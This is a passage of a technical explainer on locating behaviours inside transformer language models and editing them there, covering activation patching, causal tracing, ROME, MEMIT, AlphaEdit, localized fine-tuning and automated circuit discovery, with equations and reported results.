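# Locating a behaviour inside a language model and restricting edits to that location: methods and failure modes

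## What it means to locate a behaviour and edit only there

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers often want to change one thing about a trained model, such as an outdated fact, a memorised phone number, or its responses to a kind of request it should refuse but currently answers. They usually train the model further, which can change every number in the network. Narrower methods first search for the internal parts responsible for the behaviour, a step researchers call localization, and then change only those parts.

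### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering model internals, a transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, and many papers write "feed-forward network" for the same thing. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result on. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer does this:

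x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Blocks pass information along by "reading" from it (taking a linear projection) and "writing" to it (adding a vector). Whatever one block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. Because the stream's final state is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each term contributed to the prediction.

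An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each adding its output to the stream. Heads move information between tokens. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can carry information about the Colosseum to the last word, where the model has to produce "Rome". An MLP block works on each token's vector separately. One weight matrix expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, and another projects the result back down. Researchers often compare this to a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second supplies the associated content.

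Here, a component is any unit of the model that a researcher can measure or update separately. The size of a component varies between papers. Some papers select whole attention heads, of which even a small model has hundreds. Others treat each weight matrix inside a head or an MLP as a component, and a few use single columns of a matrix. A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a given task.

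These components contain two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the matrices, which are set during training and are the same for every input. Activations are the values that the model computes from the weights for a particular input. During training, an algorithm measures the model's error on some examples (the loss) and computes a gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more specialised dataset.

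Most localization methods measure the effect of disturbing a model's activations, but an edit changes its weights. Even if a head's output matters for the answer, its weights may not be the right ones to train.

### Ablation and activation patching

The bluntest way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which means overwriting its activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and seeing whether the behaviour breaks. But an activation carries many kinds of information at once, and ablating the component damages all of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the activations reflect that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location.

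Activation patching is more selective, because it swaps in an activation from another run of the same model. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter

1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, say, one MLP layer;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting that layer's output with the saved one;
3. checks how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved, and repeats for the other layers.

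If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find where the model represents the language of the prompt. A patching result therefore always depends on how the two prompts differ. For example, comparing a sentence about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden will not reveal the components that determine that the answer should be a country, because they behave the same way in both.

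The direction of the swap matters too. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the normal run shows which ones the model needs to maintain the behaviour, while copying from the normal run into the altered one shows which ones suffice to restore it. The two tests can identify different activations. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one of them changes nothing, so a search that only breaks heads one at a time will miss both. Circuit discovery algorithms automate such measurements over thousands of components and connections, and they have the same limits.

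Another weakness for editing is that researchers usually patch one place at a time. If patching a head shifts the gap between the scores of two candidate answers by 0.5, the shift may be different after a head earlier in the network has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that one-at-a-time patching cannot in general determine whether it will be. When they changed both heads together in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the later head's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This is reassuring for that pair of heads, but the researchers treat the result as exploratory, and fine-tuning changes many components at once.

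### The locate-then-update procedure

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, give the two-step procedure a general form under the name "locate-then-update". First, a localization method picks out the components that matter for the target task, the behaviour that the training is meant to change. Then the trainer freezes everything else and fine-tunes. The training has to serve two ends, so the quantity to minimise has two parts:

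loss on the target task + λ × loss on the retained tasks

The retained tasks are the abilities that the edit should not change (Chen and colleagues call them "pervasiveness tasks"). λ sets their weight in the training objective. At λ = 0 the training ignores them, and *Navigating by Old Maps* uses λ = 1. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) splits the objective more finely, with one term for the new answers to the edited facts, a second for the other facts in the dataset and a third for general text.

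The freezing works through a gradient mask, a pattern of ones and zeros with one entry per weight:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (mask × gradient)

The multiplication in brackets goes entry by entry. Take three weights (0.5, −0.2, 1.0) with gradient (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), mask (1, 0, 1) and learning rate 0.1. The masked gradient is (0.4, 0, 0.2), the step is (0.04, 0, 0.02), and the new weights are (0.46, −0.2, 0.98). Without the mask the middle weight would have moved to −0.19. When the selected units are attention heads, every weight belonging to a head gets the same entry: *From Parameters to Data* (2026) multiplies the gradient by one for heads that a selection step has marked as relevant to the task and by zero for all others. (Common optimisers can also shrink every weight a little at each step regardless of its gradient, so a careful implementation exempts the frozen weights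 from that as well.)

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* that the mask in this formula restricts which weights can be updated but leaves the loss function unchanged. Frozen weights are still used to compute every output. If meeting the training objective would ordinarily require changing a frozen weight, the trainable weights have to compensate, or the objective goes unmet.

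Methods for editing individual facts often calculate a new version of a single matrix directly instead of using gradient descent. They still select one place to edit and leave the rest of the model alone.

### Facts, forgetting and behaviour

People use the procedure for purposes that differ more than the shared formula suggests.

One kind of edit rewrites a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris", "is located in" and "France". A good edit changes the object, carries over to paraphrases such as "is situated in", and leaves neighbouring facts untouched, so Marseille stays in France even if the edit moves Paris to another country. Guo and colleagues edit facts about many athletes at once. In one task, the model must learn to say that every basketball player in the dataset plays golf.

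Unlearning removes knowledge without putting a new answer in its place. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition with two sets of prompts, a forget set with unwanted answers and a retain set of harmless prompts. After unlearning, the model's answers should be far from the originals on the forget set and on paraphrases of it, but much the same on the retain set. The process should also take less compute than retraining from scratch. Unlearning is harder to verify than a rewritten fact because a model can stop producing someone's phone number while its weights still hold it. A suitable attack or a little further training then brings the number back.

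The remaining use is to teach or suppress a behaviour. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ*, make models refuse particular categories of harmful request by changing under 5% of their parameters. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, start from a model that can judge the sentiment of Indonesian text and extend the skill to Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. Using 25 to 100 training examples per language, they update only the heads in the Indonesian sentiment circuit and the normalisation weights, which together make up 2.355% of the parameters in their smaller Llama model.

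Localization makes sense for changing a fact or a memorised phone number, because the model already stores it somewhere. When the goal is to teach the model a new behaviour, localization can only find the parts that already do something similar, and it is far less clear that these are the right parts to train.

### Why restrict an edit at all

The main reason to restrict an edit to one location is to limit side effects. Fine-tuning on a narrow task tends to erode unrelated abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting or, in safety training, the alignment tax. The hope is that freezing the weights behind those abilities will preserve them. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), who also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* that this works only in part. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so it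 packs them in at overlapping angles (superposition), and a single weight ends up serving several unrelated features. Freezing the irrelevant weights reduces the interference but cannot remove it, because some of the weights that can still change also serve other features.

Guo and colleagues also value their located edits for achieving more per altered parameter. Another advantage of a restricted edit is that its extent can be checked. Kasliwal and colleagues want safety controls to be auditable, and their method changes only numbers in known columns of known matrices, so comparing the old and new model files is enough to confirm the extent of the edit. The comparison doesn't guarantee how the model will behave, because a small change early in the network alters the input to everything after it.

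### Four claims that an edit can rest on

Someone who locates a behaviour, trains the selected components and gets the result they wanted may feel that the whole chain of reasoning has held up. It contains at least four separate claims:

- the selected components carry the behaviour now;
- changing those components is enough to produce the desired change;
- they are better targets than the same number of components picked at random;
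- the training needed nothing that was frozen.

Ablation and patching provide evidence about whether the located components currently produce the behaviour. Even if they do, changing them may not be enough to change the behaviour, because some models have backup heads that take over when others fail. Hase and colleagues add that a successful edit at the suggested location does not show that the location was necessary or the best available.

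Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found in an experiment on truthfulness that a location can be sufficient for an edit without being superior to other locations. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Following earlier work, they trained small classifiers on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads where the classifiers did best. Adding a "truthful" direction to the output of those heads improved the answers, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then replaced this crude intervention with an optimised one, trained on pairs of true and false answers. At the 16 selected heads, it worked about as well as an intervention trained the same way but not restricted to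 a few heads. At 16 random heads, it was often just as good. They also tried 24 single heads, one at a time, and five of those matched the full result, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier test.

The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may differ somewhat from other heads. But the experiment suggests that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located, because a good enough optimiser can make edits succeed in many places. A random control, which updates an equal number of randomly chosen components, is needed to show whether the chosen location works better than others.

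Habbati and colleagues ran that control for unlearning in image classifiers. They compared a mask selecting the weights with the largest gradients on the class to forget, a random mask of equal size, and no mask, keeping the loss and the amount of training fixed. Traces of the "forgotten" class were equally recoverable from the network's internal representations in all three cases. Before masking, about 92% of the squared gradient was in the last layers (on CIFAR-10, the simpler of their two image datasets), so the updates were concentrated in much the same place whichever mask was used. Image classifiers differ too much from language models for this result to settle the question for them, but it shows how a mask can be nearly irrelevant in a method that appears to work.

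A random control cannot test the claim about frozen components because it freezes just as many. Suppose, as in an example from *Navigating by Old Maps*, that a task depends on components B1 and B2 today, but unrestricted training would shift it to A1 and A2. A mask based on today's model freezes A1 and A2 before training begins. The localization is correct for the current model, but the edit still prevents the shift. Detecting this requires a training run in which A1 and A2 are not frozen.

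## Tracing a fact to a layer and rewriting it there

The best-known attempts to locate and edit something inside a language model concern single facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first searched for the place where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves such facts. They then rewrote facts by changing one matrix in that region. The edits worked well, but later experiments showed that this was not good evidence that the search had found the right place.

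### Causal tracing

The search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the experimenter

1. runs the model normally, saves every activation and notes the probability of "Seattle" (the clean run);
2. runs it again after adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that stand for "The Space Needle" at the model's input, so that the probability of "Seattle" falls (the corrupted run);
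3. repeats the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer puts back the activation from the clean run and lets the later layers compute from there;
4. records how much of the lost probability returns, and does the same for every other token and layer.

The recovery credited to a state is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise)

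On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state recovered as much as 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the loss. States in the late layers at the end of the prompt had strong effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was that a group of much earlier states, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, also had strong effects.

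Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to compare their effects. Restoring one block at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. A ten-layer window can locate the effect in the middle of the network, but can hardly identify one layer within it. They also restored early states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The early states then lost their effect, so whatever they contribute has to pass through the MLPs.

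Based on this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs receive a vector identifying the subject and add stored information about that subject to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. The pattern holds on average but has exceptions. In "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token is "Mitsubishi" rather than the last token of the name.

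### ROME: writing a new fact into one matrix

The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP, which projects the neurons' activations back to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations that enters W, and it identifies the subject. The value is the output Wk, which carries the model's stored information about that subject.

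Suppose that pretraining has fitted W to many old keys (the columns of a matrix K) and their values (the columns of V) with the smallest possible squared error. Then W satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The editor wants a new matrix W′ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but also maps a particular key k\* exactly to a new value v\*. Adding the constraint W′k\* = v\* with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ changes the condition to

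W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Because C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Requiring W′k\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the error that the old matrix makes on the new fact, and the denominator is a single number. The update is a column times a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

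Someone who wants to apply the formula has to find three quantities:

- **k\*** comes from running the model on texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different short random prefix, and averaging the neuron activations at the name's last token.
- **v\*** comes from gradient descent. With all weights frozen, the optimiser adjusts the MLP's output vector at that token until the model predicts the new object. A penalty keeps the predictions for "[subject] is a" close to the original, so that the Space Needle doesn't stop being a tower when it moves to Paris.
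- **C** comes from 100,000 keys collected while the model reads Wikipedia, since the keys from pretraining are not available.

So ROME does involve some training. Gradient descent finds the vector that produces the new answer, and algebra writes it into the matrix.

A two-dimensional example shows both the edit and its side effects. Let W and C be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The old matrix returns (1, 0) for this key, so the error is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The update is

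Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ = [−1 0; 1 0], so W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

with semicolons separating the rows. Now W′k\* = (0, 1), as intended. But take another subject whose key is (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, the matrix returned (0.6, 0.8) for it, and now it returns (0, 1.4). Any key k moves by Λ times its overlap with C⁻¹k\*, here 0.6. Only keys at right angles to it, such as (0, 1), keep their values.

The matrix C is meant to steer this damage away from common keys. If the Wikipedia sample had put ten times as much weight on the direction (0.6, 0.8) as on the direction at right angles to it, the same edit would have moved that key's value only to about (0.51, 0.89). But the value for the key (0, 1), which the edit didn't change before, would move to about (0.64, 0.36). With a single matrix and overlapping keys, an editor can choose to some extent which keys are damaged, but can't always avoid the damage.

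To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false replacement. Each record also has paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the answer should not change. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris should leave the Louvre there. They edited GPT-2 XL at layer 18, one fact at a time. The table gives the share of prompts on which the desired answer was more probable than the alternative.

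| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one MLP matrix | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

They also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. On average it worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, and they took this match with the traces as confirmation. However, when they tuned their fine-tuning baseline, the best layer was layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. If facts are stored in the middle layers, the best layer to fine-tune should not vary this much between models.

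### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: many facts at once

ROME was a tool for studying memory, and it breaks down when applied repeatedly. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that ROME's scores on GPT-J started to fall at 32 edits. Their replacement, MEMIT, differs from ROME in two ways.

It relaxes the demand that the matrix store each new fact exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two objectives: ROME imposes an equality, while MEMIT minimises a squared error over old and new facts together. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the errors on the new facts as the columns of R, the update is

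Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the Wikipedia estimate of KKᵀ multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the old memories count. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the value for k\* only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the value for (0.6, 0.8) would shift to (0.3, 1.1) instead of (0, 1.4).

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a change to the residual stream after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of this change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each edit alters the keys that reach the next layer.

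After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on prompts about neighbouring subjects (83.5% before editing). ROME scored about 50% on all three. Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch, but in practice new facts keep arriving, and repeated editing is harder. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact after another. With both methods, the model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse. The model also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

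AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, designed for this situation, tries to rule out such interference geometrically. It first collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero is a direction that the preserved keys hardly use. AlphaEdit keeps only these directions (eigenvalues below 0.01) as the columns of a matrix Û and forms the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. It then restricts every update to the form ΔP. If the eigenvalues of the kept directions were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero too, so

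(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the matrix would return the same values as before for all the preserved keys. A further term in the objective protects facts from earlier rounds of editing.

In the small example, if (0.6, 0.8) is the preserved key, the update can act only along (0.8, −0.6). If we ignore a term that keeps updates small, the edit still sends k\* to (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) now keeps its value exactly. But the value for the key (0, 1), which was not preserved, changes to (0.75, 0.25).

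AlphaEdit reduces side effects but doesn't remove them. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, against 65.7% for MEMIT. On neighbouring prompts, it scored 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. Some side effects may remain because AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, not every subject the model knows. Even for those keys it is approximate, because real eigenvalues are rarely zero.

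Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all three CounterFact scores had dropped to between 46% and 52% on each of the four models they tested. They suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions, but this does not easily explain why GPT-J was back at 97.8% on the edited prompts by 10,000 edits. They leave open whether that recovery is real. The edited models often generated incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the cause was the edits or a possible bug in the released code.

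Suresh and Hariharan also tried AlphaEdit on newer models. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where under half of the CounterFact edits succeeded. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a change to the matrix no longer adds a fixed vector to the stream. They suspect that this breaks the method, but didn't test this by removing the rescaling.

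### Does the trace predict where an edit will work?

The original case for ROME was that, on average, traces peak in the middle layers and edits work best there. Hase and colleagues checked whether this match holds for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the MLP layers, restoring five layers at a time. They give layers 4 to 9 as the range for ROME and MEMIT edits, but many facts had their strongest effects outside it, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the trace shows where to edit, ROME edits at layer 6, the default, should work less well on these facts than on facts with a strong trace at that layer.

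They applied ROME at nine different layers and measured success by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the fact's tracing effect was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects there. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained (R², where 1 means all of it).

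| Predictor of ROME's success | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the trace explains another 0.1 percentage points of the variation in rewrite score. These figures exaggerate the contrast because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for the trace to explain, and much of the layer's predictive power must come from the failure at the last layer. But the finding doesn't depend on these near-maximum scores, since it also held for the paraphrase and neighbour scores, for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when facts were located by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

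Perhaps inserting a false fact is simply the wrong task for a method that finds where the true one sits. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing problem. For a prompt asking where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, with "Spain" as the true answer, they

- trained the model to give the answer that it gives when noise hides the subject;
- erased the fact by lowering the probability of "Spain";
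- amplified it by raising the probability of "Spain";
- forced it by raising the probability of "Spain" while noise hides the subject, which closely copies the set-up of causal tracing.

They ran all of these, and the original task, with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% on average, which left plenty for the trace to explain, but the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most for forcing the fact by fine-tuning, which is the variant most like tracing and the least useful in practice. It added almost nothing for erasing a fact, although knowing the fact's location should help most there.

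### How an edit can work in the wrong place

The residual stream helps explain why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 normally supply "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle". An edit in layer 6 can add a vector that changes what those layers receive, or one strong enough to outweigh what they add. ROME can find either kind, because gradient descent chooses v\* by running all the later layers, including those that store the old fact, and checking whether the new answer comes out. An edit at the subject's position in the last layer can't work this way, because no attention block follows to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

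Hase and colleagues sum up their explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the original conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. They find the explanation surprising, because reordering a transformer's layers can badly damage the model, and they leave it for others to test.

Hase and colleagues' result refutes the idea that a fact's own trace identifies the best layer to edit. Causal tracing may still be right about where the model carries the information during a normal run, and the choice of layer mattered a great deal. Layer 6, chosen from averaged traces, worked well for nearly all facts. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their evidence covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and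 other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

### Fine-tuning reconsidered

The elaborate algebra may also be unnecessary if many layers can take a new fact. Papers on fact editing had regularly listed fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of its poor record to how those papers ran it. They usually trained on one edit until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next without returning, which Yang and colleagues call a depth-first pipeline. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, going through the whole dataset several times and using a small batch of examples for each update.

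They compared the two orders with everything else fixed, on 1,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. For one standard fine-tuning method on LLaMA3-8B, the share of successful edits rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. On Mistral-7B it rose from 41.1% to 100%. The cause was overwriting. When they divided the edits into five groups, depth-first training ended with 96% success on the last group but only 51% on the first, while breadth-first training reached at least 97% on all five. Larger batches then reduced the harm to the model's general abilities. (The change didn't rescue every method. One that trains only on the last token of each answer stayed at zero.)

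The MEMIT paper already contained a hint of this. At 10,000 ZsRE edits, plain fine-tuning succeeded on 69.6% and ROME on 21.0%. Meng and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning held up because it trained on all the edits together.

Yang and colleagues chose where to tune by testing locations in every layer instead of tracing. In each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, they separately fine-tuned the whole layer, the attention block, the MLP block, and each of two MLP matrices, for a total of 160 locations. They repeated the search on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning at nearly every location produced nearly every edit. The sweep amounts to an exhaustive random control, and the matrix identified by tracing has no special advantage in making an edit take hold.

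Tuning early layers gave the best results on paraphrases, with a smaller peak for later layers. Tuning a single MLP matrix in a later layer best preserved general abilities. Tuning several layers or the whole model did poorly and damaged general abilities, so restricting the edit helped. Yang and colleagues prioritised general abilities and chose the output matrix of the MLP in layer 22 for LLaMA3, the same matrix in layer 6 for Qwen, and the whole of layer 23 for Mistral. They call the method LocFT-BF.

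After 3,000 ZsRE edits with LocFT-BF, each of the three models gave the new answer for about 99% of the edits. With AlphaEdit, the rate was 64.5% on LLaMA3 and under 4% on the other two. The LLaMA3 result is far below the 94.5% reported in AlphaEdit's own paper, partly because Yang and colleagues made more edits and partly because their test was harder. They let the model write its answer freely, whereas the usual test gives it the correct beginning of the answer and scores the rest.

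In their largest test, they made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on the original prompts and 57.6% on paraphrases, and its average score on general tasks fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. They didn't repeat the full search for models this large. In a trial with 1,000 edits, success rates were above 98% whether they reused layer 6 or scaled the layer number up with the model's depth.

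These results are strong evidence that earlier comparisons underrated fine-tuning, but they don't compare it with sequential editors on quite equal terms. Breadth-first training requires all the edits at the start. For edits that arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues propose adding each to the accumulated set and fine-tuning again on the whole set, or collecting small batches first. This is often practical, but it prevents overwriting by retraining on old edits, whereas AlphaEdit is designed to protect them in the weights. Their main comparison also includes general abilities but not neighbouring facts, where fine-tuning did worst in the ROME experiments. A model can keep its scores in arithmetic and translation even if an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location also changes the Louvre's.

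### Related facts

Neighbour scores catch only one kind of side effect. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" unchanged, and Meng and colleagues note that altering both takes two edits. This is because the edit attaches a new value to the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt about Seattle produces a different key. ROME therefore changes an association that starts from one subject, which is less than what people usually mean by a fact.

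The edit can also change more about the subject than intended, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. After ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL in one sample described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The penalty on "[subject] is a" is meant to prevent this but only partly does. Every later layer takes the new vector as input, so the edit can also affect what the model outputs about related facts. Some of these effects are desirable. For example, when ROME moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond nearby.

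## How circuits of heads, layers and connections are found

Causal tracing is used to find the place that matters most for a single fact, but many behaviours depend on several components working together. To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John", a model must identify which name occurs twice and output the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) manually traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), has since become a standard test for algorithms that search for circuits automatically.

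### The search problem

Circuit-finding algorithms treat the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from each node to every later one, because a block's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. A circuit is a subset of these edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in total.

To run a circuit on its own, the experimenter has to put something in place of the missing edges. The usual substitute comes from a second prompt. For IOI, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change the second mention of the repeated name to a third name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". John and Mary are now about equally likely answers. The experimenter runs the original, clean prompt and patches in activations from this counterfactual (or "corrupted") prompt wherever an edge is missing, so that each node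 v receives the input

Σ [ i × z + (1 − i) × z′ ]

The sum runs over all earlier nodes u. Here z is the output of u in the current run, z′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Keeping every edge is equivalent to running the unmodified model on the clean prompt, and keeping none is equivalent to running it on the counterfactual prompt.

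Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state circuit discovery as an optimisation problem:

minimise the average of D(p_model(y | x), p_circuit(y | x, x′)), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

where x and x′ are the clean and counterfactual prompts, |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the full graph, and c is the required sparsity, such as 0.97. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Nobody can try all 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets of GPT-2 small's edges, so every practical method takes a shortcut.

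Faithfulness measures how well the resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Some papers report the KL divergence itself. Others use a task metric m, such as the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "John" minus its score for "Mary":

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(no edges)) / (m(full model) − m(no edges))

If the full model favours John by 3.0, the circuit by 2.5 and the fully corrupted model by 0.5, faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

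As in any patching experiment, the result depends on the second prompt. If that prompt replaced John with a random name, the search would look for whatever makes the model prefer John to that name rather than to Mary.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates what researchers used to do by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the full graph and work backwards from the output. At each node, the algorithm

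1. removes one incoming edge, substituting the counterfactual activation;
2. measures how much this raises the KL divergence from the full model;
3. makes the removal permanent if the increase is below a threshold τ, and otherwise restores the edge;
4. repeats this for the node's other incoming edges, then moves on to the next node.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

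The method runs the model at least once for every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues found that it took more than five hours on GPT-2 small, using 200 IOI examples and one high-end GPU. A 13-billion-parameter model has about 3.9 million edges, which makes the method impractical at that size. The search is also greedy, since it tests each edge with the earlier removals in place and never revisits a decision. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, visiting the edges in a different order changed the result.

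### Estimating every edge from one gradient

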